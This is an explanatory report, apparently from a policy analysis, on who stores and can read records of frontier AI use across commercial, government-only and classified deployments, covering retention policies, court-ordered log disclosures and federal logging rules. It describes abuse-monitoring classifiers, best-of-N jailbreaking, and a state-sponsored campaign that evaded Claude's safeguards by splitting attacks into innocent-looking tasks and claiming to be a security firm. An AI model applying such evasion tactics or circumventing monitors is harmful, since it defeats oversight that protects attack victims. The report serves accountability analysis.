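# Who Holds and Can Read the Records of Frontier AI Use in Commercial and Classified Deployments

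## What is a usage audit trail, and who might hold it?

A usage audit trail is the stored record of who used an AI model, when, through which account and for what. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They usually run on computers that the user does not own. The user's request (the prompt) travels to a data centre, where the model produces an answer (the output), and any machine along the way can keep a copy. Settings, contracts and law determine whether a machine keeps a copy, for how long, and who may look at it.

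Governments now use these models on a large scale. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. According to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in five months and had sent tens of millions of prompts. Once such use moves onto a classified network, whether anyone outside the executive branch can inspect the audit trail depends partly on where the log files are stored and who has the key to them.

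The term "audit trail" has broader and narrower meanings. The *audit log* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a chronological record of system activities. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger that also covers training data, model versions and approvals, so that investigators can reconstruct what changed and who authorised it. A usage audit trail is narrower because it concerns only the people who query a model. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an August 2026 memo to federal agencies, uses "audit trail" for a product feature that logs all queries and results, and notes that some products let the user switch it on or off. A trail that an employee can switch off is a weak check on that employee,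 though the agency can also keep its own.

### What one request leaves behind

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* includes a sample log entry for one request. The entry records the time, the account number, the identity that made the call, the name of the model, and the number of tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) in the input and output. It also contains the text of the prompt and the answer, up to 100 kilobytes each, with anything longer stored in a separate file.

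The stored text is the content log. The metadata log records the account, time, model and volume of each request, but not its words. Bedrock puts both in one entry, but an organisation could keep the metadata and delete the text. Metadata alone supports a fair amount of checking. For example, AWS supplies a short query that ranks callers by how much text they have sent, without anyone having to read a prompt. The ranking might reveal an employee who submits ten times as many documents as anyone else, but it cannot show what the documents were about. Bedrock records none of this until the customer turns logging on.

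Providers also run classifiers, automatic programs that give each prompt or output a risk score for how likely it is to break the rules. Providers use these scores in abuse monitoring, the automatic and human checks of usage for breaches of their rules. Abuse monitoring is part of the safety stack, which is everything a developer runs around its model to catch or block misuse. A provider may keep a score longer than the text it rates. For business customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets a normal limit of 30 days on prompts and outputs. When a classifier flags a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, so a reviewer in year five could find a high score without the text needed to check it.

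A log of configuration changes records what administrators do. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* lists the logged events, which include new and deleted access keys, invitations, role changes, failed logins and altered settings. The log contains no prompts, so it is still kept under "zero data retention", an arrangement in which OpenAI does not retain a customer's content. An investigator could still learn from it that someone gave an account new permissions the night before a suspicious burst of use.

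Access to a usage log can itself be logged. Google Cloud's Access Transparency feature records what Google's staff do when they open a customer's content, while Google Cloud's ordinary audit logs cover the customer's own people. Access Transparency has gaps, including some models that customers train and package themselves. Without such a record, nobody can establish later who read the prompts, and reading them can be an abuse too, for instance when a manager browses what subordinates have been asking.

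### Four parties to a request

Up to four organisations may have a part in a government request. The developer trained the model. The cloud operator runs the computers on which the model works. The integrator is a contractor that builds the model into a product, and the agency employs the person who asks. A typical route looks like this:

```
Agency: an analyst types a request
   ↓
Integrator: its application adds documents and instructions
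   ↓
Cloud operator: its servers run the model  ←  Developer: supplied the model beforehand
   ↓
The answer returns to the analyst by the same route
```

A log can be kept at each stop, and the logs will not match. The integrator's application may have the analyst's name and the case she is working on. The cloud operator's servers receive the assembled prompt and whatever identity the application presents, while the developer may receive nothing. If the application makes all its calls under one shared role, the operator's log will identify the application but not the analyst, unless the integrator passes her name along.

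Real chains look much like the diagram. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), by Microsoft vice president Phillips, named Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, as an early adopter of OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. In that chain, OpenAI is the developer, Microsoft is the cloud operator and Palantir is the integrator. One company can also fill two of the roles, as Google does when it serves Gemini from its own data centres. A role can also be split between companies. The Pentagon's security rules for cloud companies are in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which assesses cloud services for the department. They allow for one firm's software running on a second firm's computers in a third firm's building. The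 rules apply to all three firms, and the one with the government contract is responsible for the whole arrangement.

This scattering makes investigation hard even when nothing is secret. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank must establish which version of the model was live that day, which instructions surrounded the customer's question and who had approved them. A complete set of prompts would not be enough, and in many current deployments these facts are spread across separate engineering tools, configuration files and email threads.

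### Custody, reading and compulsion

A company "having" the data can mean three different powers: storing the records (custody), being able to open them (reading), and being able to force someone else to hand them over (compulsion).

Suppose a city housing office uses a model through a cloud operator and turns logging on. The files sit on the operator's disks, encrypted with a key that only the office can use. A tenant sues over an eviction letter that the office drafted with the model, and the judge orders the office to produce the prompts. The operator has custody, the office can read, and the court can compel. The operator could not have read the prompts if it had wanted to, and the court started with neither the files nor the key. (AWS does let customers encrypt Bedrock's logs, though how far encryption shuts out an operator depends on who controls the key.)

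The distinction matters because a developer can say it cannot view prompts without saying whether records of them exist. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the suit that Anthropic brought after the government barred its products, describes a record that the model's own developer cannot read. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, has a safeguard that records a risk score for prompts, and Anthropic cannot open the scores. A legal power to compel disclosure is useless if nobody kept a log, or if the body with that power does not know the log exists.

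### From the open internet to Top Secret

The same model can run in very different surroundings, and each step up adds limits on who may touch the machines.

At the commercial tier, anyone who pays can use a model over the public internet. Government staff can use such services for low-sensitivity data. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level (IL), and at the lowest, IL2, officials may share a cloud with private companies and the public.

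The next tier is FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for unclassified data in the government-wide programme for assessing the security of cloud services. Around this level, vendors begin to sell government-only services, which run versions of a model on separate infrastructure for public bodies.

IL4 and IL5 are Pentagon grades too, and DISA warns against confusing Impact Levels with FedRAMP's levels. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. IL5 covers the same kind of information when its owner wants stronger protection, as well as unclassified data from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command.

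Classification begins at IL6, which covers information up to Secret, the middle of the three main US levels that DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Users reach an IL6 service through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or another approved private circuit. All of the service's infrastructure must be separate from the operator's other systems, but DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. A logging feature in the commercial version may therefore exist in the Secret one too, but the log files will be on machines that few people can access.

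DISA's guide does not cover Top Secret services, and Microsoft's operates under a separate intelligence-community directive. Pentagon announcements now use "IL7" for the most highly classified systems, a label that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as semi-official. Vendors do not always gain approval one level at a time. According to Phillips, Microsoft's OpenAI service was approved at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in September 2024, then at both IL6 and Top Secret early in 2025.

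Access to the classified tiers requires both a clearance and a work-related reason to see particular information. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may have access to information up to a certain level. Companies also need their own clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. The court also found that Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, so the clearance did not give it access to the logs.

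The US government's definition of an air gap, quoted in the Estonian glossary AKIT's *air gap (2)*, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only by hand, under human control. Usually somebody copies files to a removable drive and carries it over. An ordinary commercial service can automatically send usage data to its developer every second, but each transfer across an air gap needs a person who is willing and permitted to make it. People often use the term for less strict arrangements too, such as classified networks with guarded gateways that pass approved files between classification levels. The government still decides what leaves those networks.

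### An analyst asks about a citizen

An intelligence analyst at a US agency might open an integrator's application on a Secret network and ask the model to assemble everything known about a named American citizen. The application would search the databases the agency has connected to it and pass the results to the model, which would return a profile of the person's movements, contacts, purchases and opinions.

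The analyst is invented, but the tools and data in the example are real. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that national-security agencies already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis (Amodei, 2026). *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) describes two ways agencies obtain information on Americans without a warrant, which are buying it from commercial data brokers and "incidental" collection through foreign-intelligence surveillance. Two civil-liberties advocacy groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), argued for limits on government use in a federal appeals court. They said that AI tools applied to such data can invade privacy, chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier, and that existing law protects people inadequately. Before Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, the company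 had raised a related worry with the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

It matters who can review the analyst's request because the citizen will probably never hear of it and so can't complain. Most of the people who could notice it work for the same executive branch as the analyst. An outside reviewer, such as a legislature, a court or an independent commission, might catch what her superiors missed or ordered, so some people regard outside review as a guard against abuse of power.

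The request might be proper, for example if the citizen is the target of a foreign assassination plot or under lawful investigation as a spy. He could also be the analyst's former husband, or a journalist who has annoyed her director, and the prompt might read the same in every case. The content log would contain his name and the finished profile. The metadata log would show that her account sent a lot of text late one evening, but would not identify him. A classifier might well return a low risk score, since compiling profiles is ordinary work for an intelligence analyst. None of these records would include her reason for asking unless the application had required her to enter one, so a reviewer would also need the case file.

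## Who can read the records of a commercial deployment?

Usage records are easiest to follow on ordinary commercial services, because the companies publish their rules for storing and reading logs. Those rules are mostly promises about the companies' own conduct, and outsiders can seldom test them unless a lawsuit forces a company to produce its logs.

### From request to deletion

Microsoft publishes a detailed account of how it checks use of the OpenAI models that it serves from its Azure cloud. Classifiers check each prompt and answer for harmful content and assign a severity level, and a filter can block the exchange immediately. Microsoft also checks each customer's requests over time for how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems deliberate, as when someone keeps trying to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules). Frequent or deliberate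 abuse gets a high score.

By default, Microsoft first has another AI model check a sample of the flagged material, without storing it for that purpose. An employee may step in when the automated review does not produce a confident enough result in a complicated case, or is out of service. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

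Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for human review in a separate store in each region, and separates each customer's material from the rest. The reviewers are Microsoft employees, and those who handle services in the European Economic Area work inside it. They can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they retrieve individual exchanges by request ID instead of browsing a customer's history. They must use a Secure Access Workstation, a locked-down computer for sensitive work, and must first get "just-in-time" approval from a team manager, which grants access only for the task at hand. OpenAI, whose model generated the answers, cannot see the material.

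These are sensible protections against an employee who snoops. They would be less effective if Microsoft itself decided to read the records, since the reviewer and the manager who approves access both work for Microsoft.

Microsoft is the vaguest about deletion. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a customer's post on Microsoft's help forum, points out that the company removed an earlier statement that it stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft's current description of its data handling, last revised in October 2025, gives no retention period.

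### How long providers keep the text

Elsewhere 30 days is the usual limit, but providers apply it to different records. Under OpenAI's *Your data*, which sets the terms for businesses that connect their own software to its models, OpenAI logs nearly all requests, whether or not a classifier flags them. Google may store prompts to most of its own Gemini models for up to 90 days if a classifier flags them as suspicious. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the rule depends on which company's model the customer picks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

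| Service and model | What the provider keeps for abuse monitoring | For how long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bought directly | Prompts, answers and classifier results for most requests | Up to 30 days | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, bought directly | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Customers with a zero-retention agreement, with limits for the most capable models |
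| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves, where it offers an exemption |
| Azure, OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers for human review | No published period | Customers that Microsoft approves |
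| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | Everyone |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's main commercial models | Flagged prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers, on request |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to keep text for longer when the law requires it or when they need it to deal with misuse.

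Copies also exist outside the abuse logs. Some OpenAI features save conversations or files for the customer's software to use later, and these remain until the customer deletes them. Personal Claude accounts have different terms. Anthropic removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, but if the user has agreed to let it train on chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

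Sometimes the provider can read a copy that the customer cannot. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS may keep a copy of a response for safety review even if the customer has told Bedrock not to store it, and the customer cannot access that copy. Google does not apply customers' own encryption keys to its abuse logs, so even a customer that controls its keys everywhere else cannot stop Google from reading these logs.

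### Zero data retention

Many businesses try to avoid this through zero data retention. OpenAI also offers a milder version called modified abuse monitoring. Both keep prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but zero data retention also overrides any request from the customer's software to save a response.

Zero retention does not remove every copy. Some OpenAI features still save text under it because they cannot work otherwise. OpenAI also keeps any uploaded image that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can check it. Google's customers have to set up zero retention themselves. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells them to switch off a cache that holds data for up to 24 hours, and to avoid a search feature that stores queries for three days because that storage cannot be turned off.

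Microsoft's *Limited access* restricts modified abuse monitoring to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Google offers its exemption to customers with a Master Agreement, but not to those on its standard online terms. Large organisations are therefore the most likely to avoid human review by a provider, although automatic checks on live traffic continue.

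In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing attacks that can be detected only across many requests. In one, called best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A monitor that checks each prompt without storing it could miss the attempt. Anthropic therefore keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. No employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the policy, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

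Customers disliked the change. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule. Microsoft is a large cloud operator with its own reviewers, so its reluctance suggests that companies take seriously a provider's power to read their records.

The change also affected which company could read the records of customers who used Claude through another company's cloud. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that, at launch, Bedrock customers had to agree to send their Fable 5 prompts to Anthropic, whereas text sent to earlier models had stayed with AWS. The June edition of AWS's *Data retention* confirms this. AWS has since reversed the arrangement. Its own staff now do any human review, Anthropic receives nothing,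 and the old data-sharing setting remains but has no effect.

It is less clear who can read the records on Google Cloud. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic writes that the data stays in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's tools process the logs inside Google's cloud, and Google does say that model developers run automated tools on logged data.

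OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems meant to detect patterns without letting their staff read the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI's system as an answer to Anthropic's retention rule. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a version in which the customer stores the text on infrastructure it controls and automatic systems compare related requests. If they find something, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. In a second version, OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. For severe risks, OpenAI can override these limits and, after written notice to a particular customer, retain flagged text and have people read it.

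Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that also lets customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automatic monitoring searches recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials and sends its flags to the customer, so no Anthropic employee needs to look. Anthropic plans to release the system in phases, starting in autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

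Both designs suit a bank that worries about a rogue trader or a stolen password. They are weaker against misuse ordered by the customer's leadership, because the people who receive the full alert work for that leadership. OpenAI would at least learn the alert's category and severity. Anthropic learns less from the safeguard in Claude Gov because it cannot read the safeguard's scores.

### What employers can read

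An employer that has set up the tools can usually read far more of its staff's prompts than the provider's reviewers would. Google's request-and-response log, like Bedrock's log, is off by default. A customer that turns it on gets requests and answers copied into a database table it chooses. Microsoft's customers can link Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, to Purview, its compliance-monitoring product, but an administrator with the right role has to turn on the link for each subscription.

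For staff who chat with a model directly, OpenAI and Anthropic sell enterprise versions of ChatGPT and Claude with a compliance interface that lets an employer export conversations into the software it already uses for investigations and legal requests. The interface does not cover conversations an employee has through a personal account on a phone.

The employer can also decide that the provider should have no copy. AWS supplies a sample rule that stops anyone in an organisation from setting Bedrock to anything but zero retention. The rule does not affect the organisation's own log, so the organisation could still record every prompt while leaving nothing for AWS to review.

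### Courts and police

The best-documented use of compulsion comes from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the model had reproduced. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. Until the order's main requirement lapsed in late September, OpenAI could not keep its normal deletion promise to ordinary users. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect its enterprise customers or businesses with zero retention.

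The publishers then asked for the logs themselves. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them in the ordinary course of business. The dispute narrowed to a sample of 20 million, which eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* noted came from consumer accounts. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported her view that OpenAI had not shown a threat to users' privacy, given that the logs would be de-identified and covered by a protective order, which limits how the parties may use evidence.

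District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The ruling covers 16 consolidated lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy but confirms that the company complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

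So a court can open even an enormous private log. But de-identification removes users' identities from the audit trail. The publishers can study what people asked ChatGPT, which is what they need for a copyright claim, but someone investigating a particular user would need the names restored.

The case also shows how much a litigant depends on the company to learn what records exist. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the court had still not ruled on the main copyright question in November.

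Police usually want records that identify a particular user, rather than a de-identified sample. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, and the government asked OpenAI for the name, payment details and other conversations of whoever had typed them. OpenAI counts such demands in its transparency reports, and Forbes wrote that it reported 71 requests for the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, though they predate much of its growth. Transparency reports are also a poor guide to secret demands, because US law lets companies publish the number of national-security requests only in broad ranges.

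### What provider reading has achieved

Providers defend their access to logs by pointing to the attackers they have caught. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign it had detected two months earlier and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

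In its 2026 announcement of the new safeguards, Anthropic reports substantial further evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of it involved stolen business credentials, a kind of misuse that a provider would struggle to notice without comparing traffic over time. These accounts come from a company defending its own retention policy. Still, the spying case supports the argument well, because the attack was designed to get past checks of individual prompts. It is weaker evidence about misuse by a legitimate customer with a plausible reason for its requests.

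In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft ordered a review and hired an outside law firm, Covington & Burling. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

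The reviewers did not open the stored material. Smith wrote that Microsoft had respected its privacy commitments to the customer and had examined only its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Those records showed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This was enough for Microsoft to act on, but not enough to establish what was in the recordings or what the unit had done with them. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had reported finding no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

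Microsoft's business records were available in both May and September. By September, journalists had described a specific project, so the reviewers knew where to look. A provider can therefore act on metadata without reading a customer's content, but it may need an outsider to tell it that something is wrong.

### The analyst on a commercial account

Suppose the intelligence analyst had requested her profile of the citizen through her agency's account with a commercial service. Her agency could read the request if someone had turned logging on. The provider might keep a copy for 30 days, but its staff would probably never open it, because the request might well go unflagged. Under zero retention, the provider would have no text to open, and under Anthropic's new safeguards, any flag would go to the agency itself.

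A court could order the agency or the provider to produce whatever records still existed, but the citizen would have to know enough to sue before the provider's copy expired. If the analyst had used a personal account instead, her agency's logs would not contain the conversation. The provider would have it in her chat history until she deleted it, and investigators with a warrant could request it.

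## What changes in a government-only service below the classified level?

When an agency moves from a commercial account to a government-only service, the model may stay the same, but the logs move to separate machines, public officials manage the accounts, and the developer usually sees less. Official documents give a fair amount of detail on where the data goes, but much less on whether the developer's abuse monitoring still runs.

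Some agencies restrict what staff may type rather than move to a government-only service. HHS, the US health department, approved ChatGPT in 2025 on condition that employees not enter personal, classified or controlled unclassified information, or internal deliberations.

### Separate clouds and the developer's view

In the GPT-4 era, agencies that used OpenAI's models through Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for public bodies, kept their applications and data in that cloud but sent each prompt over an encrypted link to a model in Microsoft's commercial cloud. Microsoft wrote that the prompts did not remain in the commercial cloud. It also advised agencies to apply to have data logging turned off there, which suggests that prompts from an agency that did not apply could have been logged.

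Microsoft's OpenAI service has since gained approval inside the government cloud itself. Phillips lists the approvals and the available features, but does not mention logs or abuse monitoring.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 as a version that agencies could run in their own Microsoft commercial or government cloud. The agency manages its users through an administrator's console and handles security and privacy compliance. Because the product runs on Microsoft's service, Microsoft's monitoring rules presumably apply, as does the option to request modified abuse monitoring. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether anyone outside the agency would review a flagged prompt.

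The clearest account of what a developer gives up comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the lawsuit over Anthropic's ban. According to the court, commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only its risk-score safeguard, which cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour. Claude received authorisation for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, but the court did not say which version agencies use at those levels, so an agency could have either set of safeguards.

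New contract terms may further limit what the developer can see. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, introduced a clause for AI contracts on 19 October 2026. The clause overrides any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that companies providing hosting, support or security may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A provider that wanted to read flagged prompts would presumably have to show that reading them was necessary for that purpose.

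The clause also defines "Government Usage Context", which covers records that result from the government's use of the model and either reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. A metadata log could qualify if, for example, it showed one office's usage jumping the week before an announcement.

Will notes that contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. These terms give the agency a good deal of information about the model, but the developer may learn little about how the agency uses it.

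### USAi

GSA's own platform, USAi, which offers agencies models from several developers, is the best-documented government logging system. GSA launched it as a free trial in August 2025 and began charging for it in September 2026, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

USAi collects prompts, answers and uploaded documents, and each user's name, internet address, clicks and choice of model. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, each agency manages its own users' data. The agency's administrator can read the logs for a limited time before the system deletes them, and the agency may use them for audits or to support oversight by bodies such as an inspector general. GSA promises in the policy that the model suppliers have no access to prompts, answers or documents.

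GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, presented the logs as an advantage over commercial products. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), he said that agencies get "full access to the broad telemetry", meaning data on how people use the service. He also said that each agency's content is private to that agency, and that GSA studies adoption, numbers of users, use cases and effects on the agency's work.

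A privacy assessment by GSA (2026) gives more detail, though it covers only GSA's own staff as users of USAi.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Employee | Their own prompts, uploads and answers |
| Administrators of GSA's account | User management and settings |
| Technical support staff | Troubleshooting logs and limited prompt data, when an incident requires it |
| Security staff | Audit logs and security events |
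| AI service providers | Prompts and answers, so that the model can process them |

This list differs from the privacy policy in two ways. The policy gives administrators the logs of what users typed, while the assessment mentions only accounts and settings. The policy also says model vendors have no access, while the assessment says AI service providers receive the full text. The second difference may only be one of wording. The "service provider" could be the cloud operator that runs the model, or the text could pass through a company's software without any employee being able to open it. GSA does not explain which, so it is unclear whether an outside company can read the text.

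GSA keeps the raw text of USAi prompts and answers for 30 days. It keeps a redacted version for analytics and product improvement, with no stated time limit. Employees cannot opt out of audit logging. Other systems may import the raw text, so a copy may remain after USAi deletes it. Each of those systems needs its own privacy assessment and retention rule.

Other agencies' arrangements can differ. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, tested USAi under an agreement with GSA. In FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2026), the agency expected GSA to delete its raw logs within 30 days of the agreement's end, or by July 2026 at the latest. Text from early in the trial could have been kept for months under that schedule.

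FHFA's plans also show that such logs can contain sensitive material. One project would use the models to summarise case files, including investigative documents, on people suspected of misconduct in mortgage deals. FHFA put USAi at FedRAMP's moderate level, below High. It said GSA staff have access to users' names, work email addresses and user IDs, and it reserved the right to check its own employees' activity for appropriate use.

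Agencies read these logs, often for routine reasons. Before USAi, GSA had a chatbot for its own employees, and GSA evaluators analysed the user logs from its first five weeks in spring 2025 to find out how people used it. Administrators can also look at one person's use. GSA's 2026 assessment says that USAi is not an employee surveillance tool, but it lists reports that can show an individual's log-ins, volume of use and troubleshooting records.

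### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is far larger than anything GSA has described, and its logging is harder to trace. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for IL5. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the platform later added a military version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the platform had 1.5 million users by June 2026, compared with 80,000 AI users in the department in December.

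The service stores at least some of what users type. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, lists "persistent chat histories" among the features and warns that entering personal, health or classified information is a security violation that can lead to disciplinary action. A saved chat history helps users resume earlier work, but its value as an audit trail depends on who else can search it and whether the user can delete it.

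The Pentagon's public statements clarify little about either point. When the platform opened, DefenseScoop reported that the department had banned uploads of personal data but had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, and that some service members worried about privacy. The press release on adding ChatGPT did not address security concerns such as data leakage, according to an article carried by JTNC, the military's tactical networking centre. These announcements leave unclear whether Google, OpenAI or xAI still runs its own abuse monitoring on military prompts, or whether the department has taken over that work.

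Claude was also meant to join the platform, but talks that began in autumn 2025 broke down over the limits Anthropic wanted to keep on military use.

### The rules that make agencies log

Agencies must keep security logs whatever product they buy. The main technical standard is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for federal systems that FedRAMP's baselines draw on. Its audit and accountability (AU) family requires an agency to choose which events to log and to record, for each one, what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it turned out, and who was involved. The family also requires staff to review the logs and protect them from tampering. The agency sets the retention period.

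A separate control, AU-14 ("session audit"), covers the ability to record the content of a user's session, including what the person typed. It requires agencies to consult lawyers and privacy or civil-liberties officials when they develop this capability. NIST left AU-14 out of its standard baselines, even the one for the most sensitive unclassified systems, so an agency can meet the baseline without storing any prompts.

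NIST issued the catalogue's current revision, the fifth, in 2020 and updated it in August 2025. GSA's new contract clause relies on that revision for its treatment of open-source software.

Retention periods come from M-21-31, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in August 2021. Russian hackers had broken into several agencies through SolarWinds software, and investigators found that many agencies lacked the logs to work out what had happened. The memo requires agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can search them quickly, and for another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Agencies need to keep full recordings of network traffic for only 72 hours. They must also hand over relevant logs on request to the FBI and to CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, both of which are part of the executive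 branch.

OMB kept M-21-31 in force in January 2026, when it withdrew two memos on software security. But compliance has been poor. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 large agencies had missed the memo's deadline for the most advanced level of logging.

Both rules are designed for investigating intrusions. An investigator tracing a hacker wants to know which account logged in, from what address, and which files it opened. M-21-31 also calls for logging the command that a user ran "where appropriate", and an agency could treat a prompt as a command. But the memo came out more than a year before ChatGPT and does not require that reading, so an agency could comply by keeping only a metadata log.

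USAi exceeds this minimum by storing the text, but only briefly. If GSA keeps USAi's access logs for M-21-31's full period, evidence that someone used the service will outlast the prompts by more than two years.

### The engineers behind a government cloud

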